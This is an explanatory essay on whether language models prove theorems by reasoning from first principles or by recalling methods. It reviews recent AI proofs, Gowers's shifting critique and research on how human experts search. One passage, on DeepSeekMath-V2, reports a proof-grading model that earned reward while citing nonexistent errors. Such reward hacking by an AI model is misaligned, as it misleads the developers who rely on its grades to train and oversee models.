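# Can language models reason mathematically from first principles, or do they rely on memorised methods?

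## What does it mean to reason from first principles in mathematics?

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text and usually trained further to follow instructions and solve problems. Since mid-2026, such models have settled several famous open problems in mathematics. In September, for instance, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that the standard equations of fluid flow can break down, because a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth outside force can reach unbounded speed in a finite time. The question had been open for roughly 90 years.

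Mathematicians disagree about whether such successes show that models can reason from first principles or that they rely on memorised methods. Reasoning from first principles means working from definitions and basic theorems, without a ready-made method for the problem. A memorised method is a proof technique that a model learned in training and applies to a new problem. It differs from a memorised answer, which solves only the problem it came with. Timothy Gowers (2026) suggested in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that models do best where it helps to try a great many ideas, few of them novel, until one works.

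### Finding a proof and checking one

A theorem is a statement that somebody has proved. The proof is an argument showing that the statement follows from definitions, earlier theorems and, ultimately, axioms, which mathematicians assume without proof. A lemma is a theorem used mainly as a step towards proving a larger one. Refuting a general statement takes only one counterexample, an object for which the statement is false.

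In *Lean*, a set of slides about the proof-checking language he created, Leonardo de Moura uses the theorem that the square of an odd number is odd as an example. By definition, a number n is odd if n = 2k + 1 for some whole number k. Squaring gives n² = 4k² + 4k + 1 = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1, which is also twice a whole number plus one, so n² is odd. The prover only has to come up with the expression 2k² + 2k, and a reader can check the proof by multiplying out.

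A proof that the square of 2k + 1 is odd has to write that square as one more than twice a whole number, and there is more than one way to find that number. Guess and check means proposing a complete object or lemma, testing it, and proposing another if it fails. Here, that could mean trying k², seeing that it gives the wrong total, and trying something else. The alternative is to write m for the unknown number, continue the proof until it shows that 2m + 1 = 4k² + 4k + 1, and then solve for m. This kind of placeholder is called a metavariable, and Gowers notes that it appears in ordinary papers as the phrase "to be chosen later". A proof that introduces 2k² + 2k without explanation is valid, but one that solves for it is also a motivated proof, meaning that it shows how each idea could have been found.

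In research the gap between finding and checking a solution becomes very large, and computer science has a precise version of it. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *P vs NP* describes solutions to the first as "easy to find" and solutions to the second as "easy to check". Most specialists believe the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it. In factoring, for example, checking a proposed divisor of a 200-digit number takes one division, but experts know of no fast way for an ordinary computer to find the divisor.

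Like a divisor, a proof is easy to check once someone has written it out in full formal detail. Stephen Cook (2022), in *The P versus NP Problem*, points out that a computer can recognise a correct formal proof in polynomial time, so a practical algorithm for the hardest problems in NP would let it find a proof of any theorem that has one of reasonable length. The philosophers Dean and Naibo (2024) build on results in this area to argue that finding proofs is inherently difficult. Their argument is about the task in general, so it does not show that any particular theorem is out of reach. Cook also allows that even if P and NP differ, fast algorithms might still work on most inputs.

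The difficulty is that the sequences of steps one could try in looking for a proof form a search tree, which branches at each choice. In *On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts*, Asvin G. (2025) calculates that a search for a ten-step proof with a hundred options at each step has 100¹⁰ (10²⁰) possible paths. A solver who can rule out all but three options at each step has 59,049 paths left, which a computer can search easily. Dropping unpromising branches without exploring them is called pruning, and the hard part is knowing which branches are unpromising.

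### How a language model comes to do mathematics

Developers first train a model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of writing, which includes textbooks, lecture notes and mathematical discussions. In *Thinking Machines*, Asperti, Naibo and Sacerdoti Coen (2026) say this stage teaches a model to simulate the patterns of reasoning in human writing, but is not designed to teach reasoning itself. A model presumably learns most of its methods at this stage. This stage also creates a persistent problem for anyone who tests models, because the training data may be contaminated, meaning that it contains the test problem or its solution.

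The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training adjusts it towards the attempts that earn a reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes this in detail. An experimental model called R1-Zero wrote 16 attempts at each question, and a program compared each final answer with the known correct one and checked the layout. Each attempt's score was its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, and layout is ignored, each right attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes attempts like the right ones more likely. R1-Zero had no worked solutions to imitate at this stage.

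R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its attempts also grew much longer. (A language model trained to write out long working before it answers is called a reasoning model.) It began to re-examine its steps, to try alternative approaches, and at one point to use the word "wait" far more often. DeepSeek's researchers say the model developed these habits by itself, but reinforcement learning may have strengthened a habit that was already there. As Asperti and colleagues observe, people on the web often write "wait" or "hold on" just before they rethink something, and a model can pick up the pattern from text alone.

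Rewarding models for final answers has limits. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a model can solve a problem and lose the reward because it formats the answer differently. More seriously, a model can reach a right answer by bad logic, and many theorems have no final answer to compare. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a second model to grade whole proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and rewarded the proof-writing model according to the grade. The grader could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right mark while citing errors that did not exist, so they trained another model to check whether the cited errors were real.

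How a model is used after training matters about as much as the training itself. For the hardest problems, Shao and colleagues started with 64 candidate proofs, ran 64 checks on each, and had the model rewrite the best ones for up to 16 rounds. With this much computation, the system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human scored 90. OpenAI worked on a far larger scale for Navier–Stokes. The successful group ran about 10,000 agents at once, each an instance of the model that could run code, consult a stored copy of the internet and message the others. They reached the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started.

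OpenAI then spent another 17 hours having a model translate the proof into Lean and verify it. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The user, human or machine, writes commands that transform the goal until nothing remains to prove. According to Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the system turns those commands into an explicit proof object, which is checked by a small trusted program called the kernel, so a mistake in the rest of the software cannot get a false theorem accepted. This work used to be very slow. In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, John D. Cook (2026) estimates that formalising OpenAI's 166-page paper by hand would take 132,800 hours, or 800 hours a page. His estimate depends on a guess about how much denser research papers are than textbooks, but even if that guess were wrong by a factor of a hundred, the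 model would still have saved a lot of time.

Lean's kernel checks only whether a proof is correct. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), the mathematician Alex Kontorovich remarks that Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35, which is true but of no interest. The kernel also doesn't check where a proof came from, so it accepts a correct proof whether it was copied from an old paper, took a year of thought, or came after ten thousand failed attempts.

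### From recall to invention

Neither people nor machines work from the axioms alone. Even the proof assistant Lean relies on earlier results. Its kernel does not recheck a theorem each time a later proof uses it, as a contributor to the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2020) explained. Participants at a Simons Foundation workshop in 2025 helped complete a formal proof of the prime number theorem, which describes how primes become rarer among larger numbers, and the lemmas they coded went into Lean's library for others to build on. Mathematicians writing in prose leave out far more logical detail, and John D. Cook notes that a single sentence in a research article can rest on anything previously published.

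Reasoning from first principles is a matter of degree. It depends on how advanced the starting facts are and how much of the method the solver already has, and these can vary separately. A textbook exercise may start from bare definitions and still need only a routine induction, while a research paper may use a dozen deep theorems in a way no one had thought of. The debate about language models is mostly about how much of the method they already have.

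A puzzle that Asvin G. discusses helps to lay out the range. Remove two diagonally opposite corners from a chessboard. Can dominoes cover the 62 squares that remain? Trying one arrangement after another teaches a solver almost nothing. But every domino covers one light square and one dark square, and the missing corners have the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. No covering exists. Solvers can arrive at that argument from quite different places:

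| Place on the scale | What the solver already has | How the solver gets to the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling an answer | This puzzle and its solution | Repeats the argument |
| Applying a known method | Colouring arguments for other tiling puzzles | Tries the usual colourings here |
| Combining known methods | Colouring from one subject, counting arguments from another | Sees that the two together rule out a covering |
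| Inventing a method | Only general advice, such as "look for something that never changes" | Comes up with colouring as a way to study tilings |

The written proof could be word for word the same in all four cases. Its place on the scale depends on what the solver knew beforehand, which is hard to establish for a model trained on much of the mathematical literature. Models have certainly solved some problems by recall. In *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* (2026), Gowers recalled that many early "solutions" by models to problems posed by Paul Erdős, who left a large number of open questions, consisted of noticing an answer already in the literature.

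Methods also move along the scale as people learn them. Leonhard Euler showed that no walk could cross each of Königsberg's seven bridges exactly once, by counting how many bridges met at each piece of land. That count, now called the degree of a vertex, was a new idea at the time, but graph theory students now use it routinely. The line between combining ideas and inventing them is also unclear. Descartes used coordinates to apply algebra to geometry, and Asvin G. counts the result as a new mathematical language. Calling a model's proof a combination of known ideas is therefore not enough to dismiss it, since the same description seems to fit Descartes's work.

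### Three claims that need separate evidence

Sceptics of mathematical AI can mean at least three things: that models prove less than experts do, that they find proofs differently from experts, or that they produce no new methods.

Whether models prove less than experts is a question about output, so the natural evidence is performance on problems that neither has seen solved. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* reports that in a February 2026 challenge called First Proof, mathematicians set ten research-level questions that were unlikely to be in any model's training data, and AI systems solved more than half with varying amounts of human help. Failures have to be counted too, and the mathematician Terence Tao told the magazine that the successes were scattered among "a big sea of unreported failures". A list of theorems shows what models can do at their best, but not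 how often they succeed. The comparison must also account for labour and time, and it is not clear how many mathematicians, working for how long, would be a fair match for 10,000 agents over 88 hours.

A claim about how models find proofs needs evidence about the search, such as how many attempts a system makes, how soon it abandons the bad ones, and what happens when it gets less time. OpenAI reports that the agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens while resolving Navier–Stokes. Those figures measure the amount of work but not what share of it went into failed approaches. There is also little evidence about how humans search, because published proofs usually omit failed attempts. Gowers proposes giving carefully designed problems to weaker models that developers have partly shielded from the literature, to see which kinds they can solve. He concedes that the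 experiment would not be easy.

Experts have to read models' proofs and compare them with earlier work to judge whether the methods are new. One clear case of a new method would refute the claim that models produce none, while a long run of unoriginal proofs could only make that claim more plausible. But a clear case is hard to confirm, because an idea that looks new may already appear in a paper few people remember. Even the people involved can be unsure who deserves credit. Ravi Vakil, a Stanford mathematician who found a proof idea while working with a Google model, asked "Who is that idea due to?" in Quanta Magazine.

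Success at proving theorems does not settle how a system searches or whether its methods are new. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, outplayed the best humans using only moves already in the game, and Asvin G. attributes this to its skill at choosing which ones to explore. A mathematical system could likewise prove more than any expert by running quickly through known methods and their combinations. The Navier–Stokes proof is strong evidence against a general claim that models prove less than people, but by itself it provides little evidence about how the agents searched or whether their method was new. A system that searches in an unfamiliar way may still stumble on an idea that nobody has had before if it tries enough things.

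## What do the critics claim, and how has the claim changed?

Timothy Gowers, the best-known critic, is a Cambridge mathematician who won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in 1998. He leads a group that tries to get computers to prove theorems, and has wanted machines to be good at this for years. In 2025 he expected models to struggle with research mathematics. He has since accepted that they can do it, and his remaining doubts are about how they search and whether their ideas are surprising. Other prominent critics have also conceded that models solve major problems, and now object mainly that people gain too little understanding from the proofs.

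### The plateau forecast of 2025

In May 2025, Gowers gave a talk on large language models (LLMs) called *Why are LLMs not Better at Finding Proofs?* He developed an answer in a blog post the same year, *Creating a database of motivated proofs*. He wrote that models were already "remarkably good" at mathematics, at least compared with what he would have expected three years earlier. But he thought they relied on guess and check, and that even their successful guesses tended to use techniques they had seen before.

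If that picture was right, and if developers stuck to current approaches, Gowers expected progress to plateau. Models would become very good at questions that a mathematician with the right expertise and good instincts would find reasonably straightforward, and would struggle with everything else, including research-level problems, which are "almost by definition" those that experts don't find straightforward. He accepted that a model would sometimes spot an easy argument the experts had missed, but he didn't think this would make it capable of research. He thought much of the argument also applied to systems based on reinforcement learning, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, though for slightly different reasons.

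Gowers's forecast was also an argument for a different kind of training data. His group had won a grant to build a public database of motivated proofs, aiming for about 1,000 entries in two years. Contributors would build each proof by selecting expressions on a screen and choosing from short menus of standard moves. They could not type in a formula, so it would be hard to introduce an object without showing where it came from. Gowers hoped that a model trained on such proofs would stop resorting to guess and check when it got stuck.

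### How the forecast fared

The forecast was wrong. Without Gowers's database, models went on to solve research problems that experts had been stuck on for decades. One of the clearest cases came in early August 2026, when OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems, including one in combinatorics about multicolour Ramsey numbers. If every pair of points in a set is joined by a line in one of k colours, the Ramsey number is the smallest number of points that guarantees a triangle with all three sides the same colour. OpenAI's model proved that this number grows faster than exponentially as k increases. Gowers had once worked on the problem, and wrote that he hadn't necessarily expected to see it solved in his lifetime.

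After the Navier–Stokes proof in September, OpenAI released more than 700 research papers on 6 October. The number theorist Frank Calegari (2026) wrote in *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it* that some of them were wrong, but he also called AI "undeniably capable" of groundbreaking work across many areas of mathematics. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that gives the best possible bound on how far the count of prime numbers differs from its predicted value. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, without a conventional paper. Independent mathematicians verified it the next day using several proof checkers.

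Many others besides Gowers underestimated the models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that just before the announcement, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus still expected a solution around 2035. In July their estimate had been in the 2040s.

The forecast was conditional, so a defender could argue that developers changed course, since running 10,000 agents on one problem for days is arguably not a 2025 approach. But they did not make the change that Gowers had thought necessary, which was to train models on accounts of how people discover proofs. The Riemann proof is weaker evidence than Navier–Stokes about what models can do alone, because it had a human guide. Alpöge says that he chose the initial line of attack and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. The proof is still hard to reconcile with the idea that the system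 struggles with research-level problems.

Another possible defence is that the problems turned out to be straightforward. In August Gowers reported that experts were often amazed by a model's solution at first, then decided that a suitable person could have found it quite easily with a small hint. This may be true in many cases, but most proofs look easier once you have read them. In May Gowers had described an improvement to a published result that became obvious only after the original argument was restated in different terms. If a problem counts as straightforward whenever its solution looks easy in hindsight, almost no result could have proved the forecast wrong. We should instead judge a problem by how hard experts found it before they saw the answer, and by that standard the Riemann hypothesis does not count as straightforward.

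### The narrower claim of 2026

Gowers had begun to revise his view well before the largest of these results. On 8 May 2026 he wrote that he had just made "a fairly large revision" upwards, because ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had produced PhD-level research in about an hour with no serious mathematical input from him. He now thought that if a problem had an easy solution that people had overlooked, a model had a good chance of finding it. In 2025 he had treated such cases as exceptions. By May 2026 they seemed common enough to make training new PhD students harder, because supervisors often start students on gentle problems, which models could now solve.

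In the same post, Gowers noted that clever arguments from models often turned out to have precedents. He wrote that it was "still just about possible" to take comfort in the thought that models were merely putting together existing knowledge, but added that quite a lot of good human mathematics does the same. In his own collaborations, models had made useful contributions but had not yet come up with game-changing ideas. He was also unsure how well they would do in areas where researchers start with a set of related ideas and explore, since this requires judging which observations are interesting.

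Later that month an OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A reader's comment in the blog post *On the mathematical abilities of LLMs* quotes Gowers as saying that AI had "now solved a major open problem". Around the same time, Castelvecchi (2026) wrote in the *Nature* feature *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* that the systems were "still mostly rehashing" techniques from the literature. The two statements are compatible because Gowers was describing a result and Castelvecchi was describing the systems' methods.

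Gowers published his most careful version of the criticism on 12 August, a few days after OpenAI announced its ten results. He called the results "extraordinarily impressive", but argued that models could not yet be better than all humans at every aspect of mathematics because, given their speed, they would then have produced many more results. He suggested that people were still better, "for the moment", at finding surprising and conceptual arguments, which require digging deeper and deeper into a problem.

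Gowers then tried to say which problems might favour humans. The search tree would have to be too large for a computer to explore with moderate mathematical ability and brute force, but a mathematician with a good enough "nose", his word for a sense of when one is making progress, would have to be able to prune it and reach the solution. He called these conditions "quite stringent". In 2025 he had expected models to struggle with research problems in general. Now he thought people might keep an advantage for a while on a special class of problems, though he did not expect even that to happen.

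Gowers acknowledged that the evidence for this narrower claim was thin. He relied on experts' comments on several solutions and on his own conversations with ChatGPT 5.6 Pro, and said he had no scientific answer. He had also pointed to a shortage of results, but eight weeks later OpenAI released its 700 papers. Critics can no longer cite such a shortage as evidence of a weakness, though the release doesn't show that models are better than people at everything.

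Others were still making stronger claims that month. The essay *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026), on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, described models as "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians", though it accepted that they were producing stunning results at the level of PhD researchers. It presented its examples as illustrations of the models' limitations as well as their abilities. One was an attempt by Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, at which Claude and Alpöge succeeded about three months later.

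A milder response was that mathematicians would adapt, as they had when computers took over routine calculation. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* found that many held views close to this. In the past, people have always been able to find new problems that computers could not solve. Whether they can keep doing so depends on whether any substantial class of such problems will remain, which is the question Gowers raised.

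### How headlines overstated Gowers's view

Some coverage of the August post presented a description of current models as a judgement on what models can ever do. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* cites a summary by The Decoder, another technology site, in which top mathematicians called language models strong calculators but poor creative thinkers. But Gowers had said that models could find proofs of difficult statements, and that he was not claiming there was anything they would never do. He expected them to overcome the remaining hurdle, probably "quite soon", and did not rule out that they would develop a nose as good as a human's within a year or two.

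The Next Web reports most of this correctly and points out that Gowers did not predict a stall, but its headline is misleading. Gowers observed that almost all of the most famous results so far had been counterexamples, but argued that this was probably a side effect of how models search. Anyone who remembered only the headline would have been surprised in November, when the Riemann proof established a general statement that most mathematicians already believed.

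Gowers doesn't clearly belong to the opposite camp either. In July 2026 he explained in *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration* why he had not signed a statement on mathematics and AI that more than 3,000 people had endorsed, even though it came out of a workshop he had attended. He wrote that concrete disagreement with the statement was not his main reason. By September he expected some readers to regard him as "pro-AI", so he disclosed his connections with OpenAI. He has contacts in its mathematics group, early access to some models and free use of the Pro versions, but the company has never paid him.

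### The "bitter lesson"

He disclosed those connections on 17 September in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026), which also contains his plainest concession. His Cambridge group had been trying to get computers to prove interesting theorems by understanding as well as possible how people do it. He wrote that language models could now "clearly do it" without the group's insights, so one of the main motivations for the work had disappeared and the group had to "swallow the bitter lesson". They had always known that this might happen, but the speed surprised them.

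The phrase "the bitter lesson" is the title of a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. He argued that general methods that use growing computing power have repeatedly beaten systems built around researchers' own understanding of a task. One of his examples was chess, where programs that searched very deeply overtook those that relied on human knowledge of the game.

When Gowers accepted the lesson, he gave up the idea that a computer has to imitate human discovery to prove interesting theorems. He did not say that models already search as people do. The lesson fits quite well with his suggestion in August that broad knowledge and speed might make up for inefficient search. He still thinks it is worth studying how people find proofs, but as an intellectual exercise for its own sake. He wrote this two months before the Riemann proof, so it is not his verdict on that result.

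### From ability to understanding

The letter that Gowers declined to sign came from 25 other Fields Medal winners. Tao (2026) published it in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* on 11 September. The signatories begin by accepting that models have improved enough that they "can solve major outstanding problems in many fields". They object that AI companies use open problems as a benchmark, while mathematicians solve them mainly to gain conceptual understanding. They fear that mass-producing true-or-false answers would destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop.

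Gowers agreed that people learn a lot from working on a problem even if they never solve it. When he was about 11 and trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, he wrote out the differences between successive cubes, then the differences between those, and saw a pattern. The cubes 1, 8, 27 and 64 differ by 7, 19 and 37, which differ by 12 and 18, which differ by 6. If you start with nth powers and take differences n times, you always get the constant n!, or 1 × 2 × ... × n. This didn't help him prove the theorem, but he understood the topic much better when he met it later. A student who asks a model for the answer would miss that experience.

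Gowers still did not accept that understanding is the proper main goal of mathematics. Some mathematicians mostly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that end, while others mostly want to understand and solve problems to get there. Gowers thought the subject had benefited from having both, and worried that the letter implied that a large share of mathematicians, himself included, had the wrong temperament. Gowers, the most prominent early critic of the models' abilities, therefore does not fully share the objection that many of his colleagues now put first.

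The October release gave mathematicians more practical grounds for complaint. Calegari thought OpenAI's papers contained some tremendous ideas but were "atrociously written" and broke the community's rules on giving credit. He also observed that they had barely touched the general problems central to the Langlands program, a vast set of conjectures linking number theory to other parts of mathematics. That was a real limit when he wrote on 1 November, but his argument did not depend on it. He thought that even solving every problem in the program would not end number theory, just as the periodic table did not end chemistry.

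After the Riemann proof, Peter Sarnak, a number theorist at Princeton, took the argument about understanding further. Asked whether the hypothesis had been proved, he would say only that it had been "verified", and admitted that he was "being very picky". He told Xinhua that he considers something a theorem "only if we can understand it and explain it" in a lecture (*Acclaimed mathematician stresses human understanding of math in AI era*, 2026). This is stricter than the usual standard for a proof. The Lean proof meets the usual standard, so the Riemann hypothesis is proved.

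Sarnak's objection may also be temporary. If a theorem is something people can explain, the same proof can become a theorem as mathematicians work through it. Mowshowitz reports that Alpöge expects others to simplify the argument massively, probably very soon. If nobody managed to simplify it, Sarnak's distinction would matter much more.

Sarnak did not deny the model's ability, and said that a machine can "go further than us when it sits on our shoulder", meaning that it depends on tools that people developed. This part of his criticism is closest to the question of memorised methods, though human mathematicians depend on such tools too. He also worried about who controls the machines, which is a separate question from how they reason. Xinhua quotes him as saying that companies should not get to "decide what are theorems" just because they alone have the computing power.

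In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede propose that, by definition, a proof must be something people can share and understand, and must give them insight. They point out that published human proofs are often incomplete and contain small mistakes, which suggests that mathematicians want more from a proof than formal correctness. But under this definition, whether a model has proved something tells us less about what it can do, because a model could settle every open question in mathematics without proving anything if people didn't understand its arguments.

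In the strongest version of the critique at the end of 2026, critics accept that models can prove theorems that experts could not. They argue that models may still do so mainly by searching very quickly through methods that people developed, so humans could keep an advantage on problems where such a search is hopeless and good judgement is essential. They add that a proof nobody can explain leaves much of a mathematician's work undone.

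## How do expert mathematicians find proofs, and how much do they rely on known methods?

If people still have an advantage where good judgement matters, they must do some part of finding a proof better than models do. In 2022, well before language models could do research, Gowers observed in *Announcing an automatic theorem proving project* that people seem to find proofs with remarkably little backtracking, and asked how they prune the search tree so heavily. He wanted to write programs that searched only where a human would also have to search. He thought that letting a program try "silly" options that no person would consider was a way of avoiding the question.

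In the abstract of a 2017 talk, *How do human mathematicians avoid big searches?*, Gowers predicted that computers would probably become better than people at finding proofs within a few decades.

### Proofs that show where their ideas come from

A motivated proof has no unexplained steps, which mathematicians sometimes call rabbits out of a hat. *Data for Mathematical Copilots* (Frieder, Gowers and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference between motivated and unmotivated proofs with Cantor's theorem, which implies that some infinite sets are larger than others. Suppose a function f assigns a subset f(x) of a set X to each element x of X. According to the theorem, f always misses at least one subset. The usual proof introduces, without explanation, the set of all x that do not belong to f(x), and then checks that f misses it.

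In the motivated version, the prover doesn't yet know which subset to use, so writes it as the set of all x with property P, where P is a metavariable. This set has to differ from f(y) for every y, so for each y some element must belong to one and not the other. The only element available is y itself, so the prover tries that. Then y must have property P exactly when y is not in f(y). So P has to be the property "x is not in f(x)", and the prover has found the mysterious set by solving a kind of equation.

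Gowers wants to describe this way of working precisely enough for a computer to follow. In his scheme, a solver's proof-discovery state consists of the questions they have asked, the results they have proved and the logical links between them. For example, they might know that one question is a special case of another, or that answering yes to one would produce a counterexample to the other. Each move takes the solver from one state to the next. Gowers wants to find a finite list of moves that can generate every motivated proof but cannot produce steps that seem to come from nowhere.

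One move is to recall a theorem, but only one that is obvious to think of. For example, a solver who wants to show that a continuous function takes the value 1 somewhere would naturally think of the intermediate value theorem. By this theorem, a continuous function that is below 1 at one point and above 1 at another must equal 1 somewhere in between. Gowers suggests a rule of thumb: a theorem is obvious if ChatGPT mentions it early in response to a prompt that doesn't hint at the answer. When he tried this example, the intermediate value theorem was the second suggestion, even though he had not said that the function was continuous. By 2025, he already trusted a language model as a guide to which theorems were natural to recall.

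Other moves restrict how the solver introduces new objects. The solver can use something already in the proof-discovery state, try an extreme case such as the smallest or simplest object available, or, failing those, use a metavariable. A solver who gets stuck can also ask a related question. They might generalise by dropping a hypothesis and checking whether the result still holds. If it doesn't, a counterexample may show why the hypothesis was needed. Or they might specialise by proving an easy case and looking for features of the argument that carry over.

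Gowers's database would record sequences of such moves. He expected contributors to find the list incomplete, and planned to add moves when somebody had a convincing explanation that the platform could not express. He also planned to pay moderators to catch unexplained steps. The platform was due by the end of 2025, but Gowers (2026), in the abstract for a March 2026 talk, still called it a "very preliminary" prototype that lacked many necessary features. It is therefore too early to say whether a short list of moves can cover most of what mathematicians do.

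### A worked example: N consecutive composite numbers

A composite number is a whole number greater than 1 that is not prime, such as 4, 6 or 9. For every N, there are N composite numbers in a row. ProofWiki's *Existence of Prime-Free Sequence of Natural Numbers* gives the standard proof, which uses the factorial (N+1)! = 1 × 2 × ... × (N+1). Consider the N numbers

(N+1)! + 2, (N+1)! + 3, ..., (N+1)! + (N+1).

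Each k from 2 to N+1 divides (N+1)!, so it also divides (N+1)! + k, which makes every number in the list composite. The proof is correct, but a reader may wonder why anyone would think of a factorial, or start the list at 2.

To find the proof, we can write the N numbers as x+1, x+2, ..., x+N and choose x later. We want x+k to have a divisor other than 1 and itself. Any number that divides both x and k also divides x+k, and the obvious divisor of k is k itself. So it would be enough for k to divide x.

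This works for every k except 1. Knowing that 1 divides x+1 is useless whatever x we choose, so we need to change the list. We can drop x+1 and add a number at the other end, which gives x+2, x+3, ..., x+(N+1). Now we only need an x that is divisible by every whole number from 2 to N+1. Their product, (N+1)!, works.

For N = 3, it is enough for x to be divisible by 2, 3 and 4. The factorial gives x = 24 and the numbers 26, 27 and 28, but x = 12 also works and gives 14, 15 and 16. In fact, x only needs to share a prime factor with each of 2, 3 and 4, so x = 6 works too and gives 8, 9 and 10, the first three composite numbers in a row. The search for x shows that the factorial is just one convenient choice, which someone who has only seen the standard proof might not realise.

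In the mailing-list discussion *Talk on Formal Verification*, Paulson (2016) argued that artificial intelligence lacked insight, using the problem of finding 100 consecutive composite numbers. He credited the example to Gowers and did not think a computer had any hope of solving problems of this type. He noted that the prime number theorem implies such a run exists, since the average gap between primes near a large number n is about the natural logarithm of n, which grows without limit. But he wanted a proof that constructs one. Timothy Chow (2016) replied with the numbers from 101! + 2 to 101! + 101, which have 160 digits each.

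A computer can also find 100 consecutive composites without any insight, by testing whole numbers in order. It almost immediately reaches the first such run, which starts at 370,262. This settles the case N = 100, but proving that a run exists for every N requires an idea that works for all N at once. The motivated proof needs only the definition of a composite number and a basic fact about divisors, so it is a small example of reasoning from first principles. But the solver still used familiar techniques, such as leaving x to be chosen later and multiplying numbers to get a common multiple.

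### What experts keep in memory

Some of psychologists' clearest results on how much experts owe to memory come from chess. Alan Schoenfeld's *Learning to think mathematically* (1992), a review of research on mathematical problem solving, describes how Adriaan de Groot briefly showed chess positions to masters and novices, then asked them to rebuild the positions on another board. When the positions came from the middle of typical games, the masters were nearly perfect and the novices did badly. When the pieces were placed at random, the masters did no better than the novices. Schoenfeld credits both tests to de Groot, but the random-board comparison is usually credited to William Chase and Herbert Simon, who published it in 1973.

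The usual explanation for the masters' advantage is that they recognise familiar groups of pieces, and researchers have estimated that a master knows about 50,000 of them. Better memory alone should have helped them on the random boards too. Recognising familiar groups also sometimes led the masters to make mistakes, because when a position was almost standard, they often rebuilt the standard one.

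Stored patterns also help people think about more at once. Most people can hold only about seven items in mind, which is why it is so hard to multiply 637 by 829 without paper. But a familiar pattern counts as one item, however complicated, so an expert can think about six or seven chess pieces as easily as a beginner thinks about one.

People can also recognise types of mathematical problem from their opening words. Hinsley, Hayes and Simon read out the beginnings of school word problems and asked people what they expected to come next. After hearing only "a river steamer", one person predicted a question comparing travel times upstream and downstream. People who recognise a type of problem this quickly can recall the relevant equations before they have worked out what the problem says, which rules out most other approaches without having to try them.

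Even general advice about problem solving seems to depend on detailed knowledge. In *How to Solve It* (1945), George Pólya recommended strategies such as looking at special cases. Research up to the 1970s found little evidence that teaching these strategies helped students much. Schoenfeld thinks the descriptions were too vague for anyone who didn't already know how to use them, because one piece of advice covers a dozen or more different techniques. For example, if a problem involves a whole number n, it may help to try n = 1, 2, 3 and look for a pattern. But if it is about the roots of polynomials in general, it is better to try polynomials that are easy to factorise.

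In another of Schoenfeld's examples, each term of a sequence is the average of the two before it, and the solver has to find the limit. The useful special case starts with 0 and 1, continues 1/2, 3/4, 5/8, 11/16, and approaches 2/3. This correctly suggests that if the first two terms are a and b, the limit is two-thirds of the way from a to b, or (a + 2b)/3. Students can learn these narrower strategies, so what looks like good general judgement may partly be a large collection of specific habits.

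### How experts control a search

Memory is only part of expertise. Schoenfeld collected more than 100 videotapes of high school and college students working on unfamiliar problems. In about 60% of the attempts, the students read the problem, quickly chose an approach and never reconsidered it, so they were bound to fail if that approach was wrong.

Schoenfeld's slides, *Learning to Think Mathematically*, describe two students who had to find the largest triangle whose corners lie on a given circle. They guessed, correctly, that it should be equilateral, and started calculating its area. Twenty minutes later they could not say how the area would help. It would not have helped, because the area of one triangle doesn't show that all the others are smaller. They could instead have fixed two corners and asked where to put the third. The area is greatest when the third corner is as far as possible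 from the line through the other two, which makes the two sides that meet at the third corner equal. This applies to every pair of corners, so the largest triangle must be equilateral.

For comparison, Schoenfeld recorded a mathematics professor working on a difficult two-part problem. The professor spent more than half of his time trying to make sense of the problem before committing to an approach. He kept commenting on his progress, saying for example that he didn't know where to start, or that he needed only one more technique to finish. He came up with plenty of bad ideas but dropped them. He solved the problem, which most of the students did not, even though he could recall fewer of the relevant facts and procedures than most of them could.

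That last detail is probably the best evidence in this research that experts have an advantage beyond what they remember. It comes from one person, although Schoenfeld says the contrast is fairly typical. The professor also had years of practice at solving problems in general, so he may have relied on stored habits of a different kind.

Schoenfeld also tried to teach this kind of control. In his college course, students spent about a third of class time working in small groups, and he would interrupt to ask what they were doing, why they were doing it and how it would help. At first they usually had no answer, but by the end of the term they were discussing the questions before he asked. After the course, students stuck with their first idea regardless in fewer than 20% of attempts, and they solved more problems. One pair made two bad starts and spent eight and a half minutes on complicated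 calculations during the second. Then they stopped, started again and soon found a solution.

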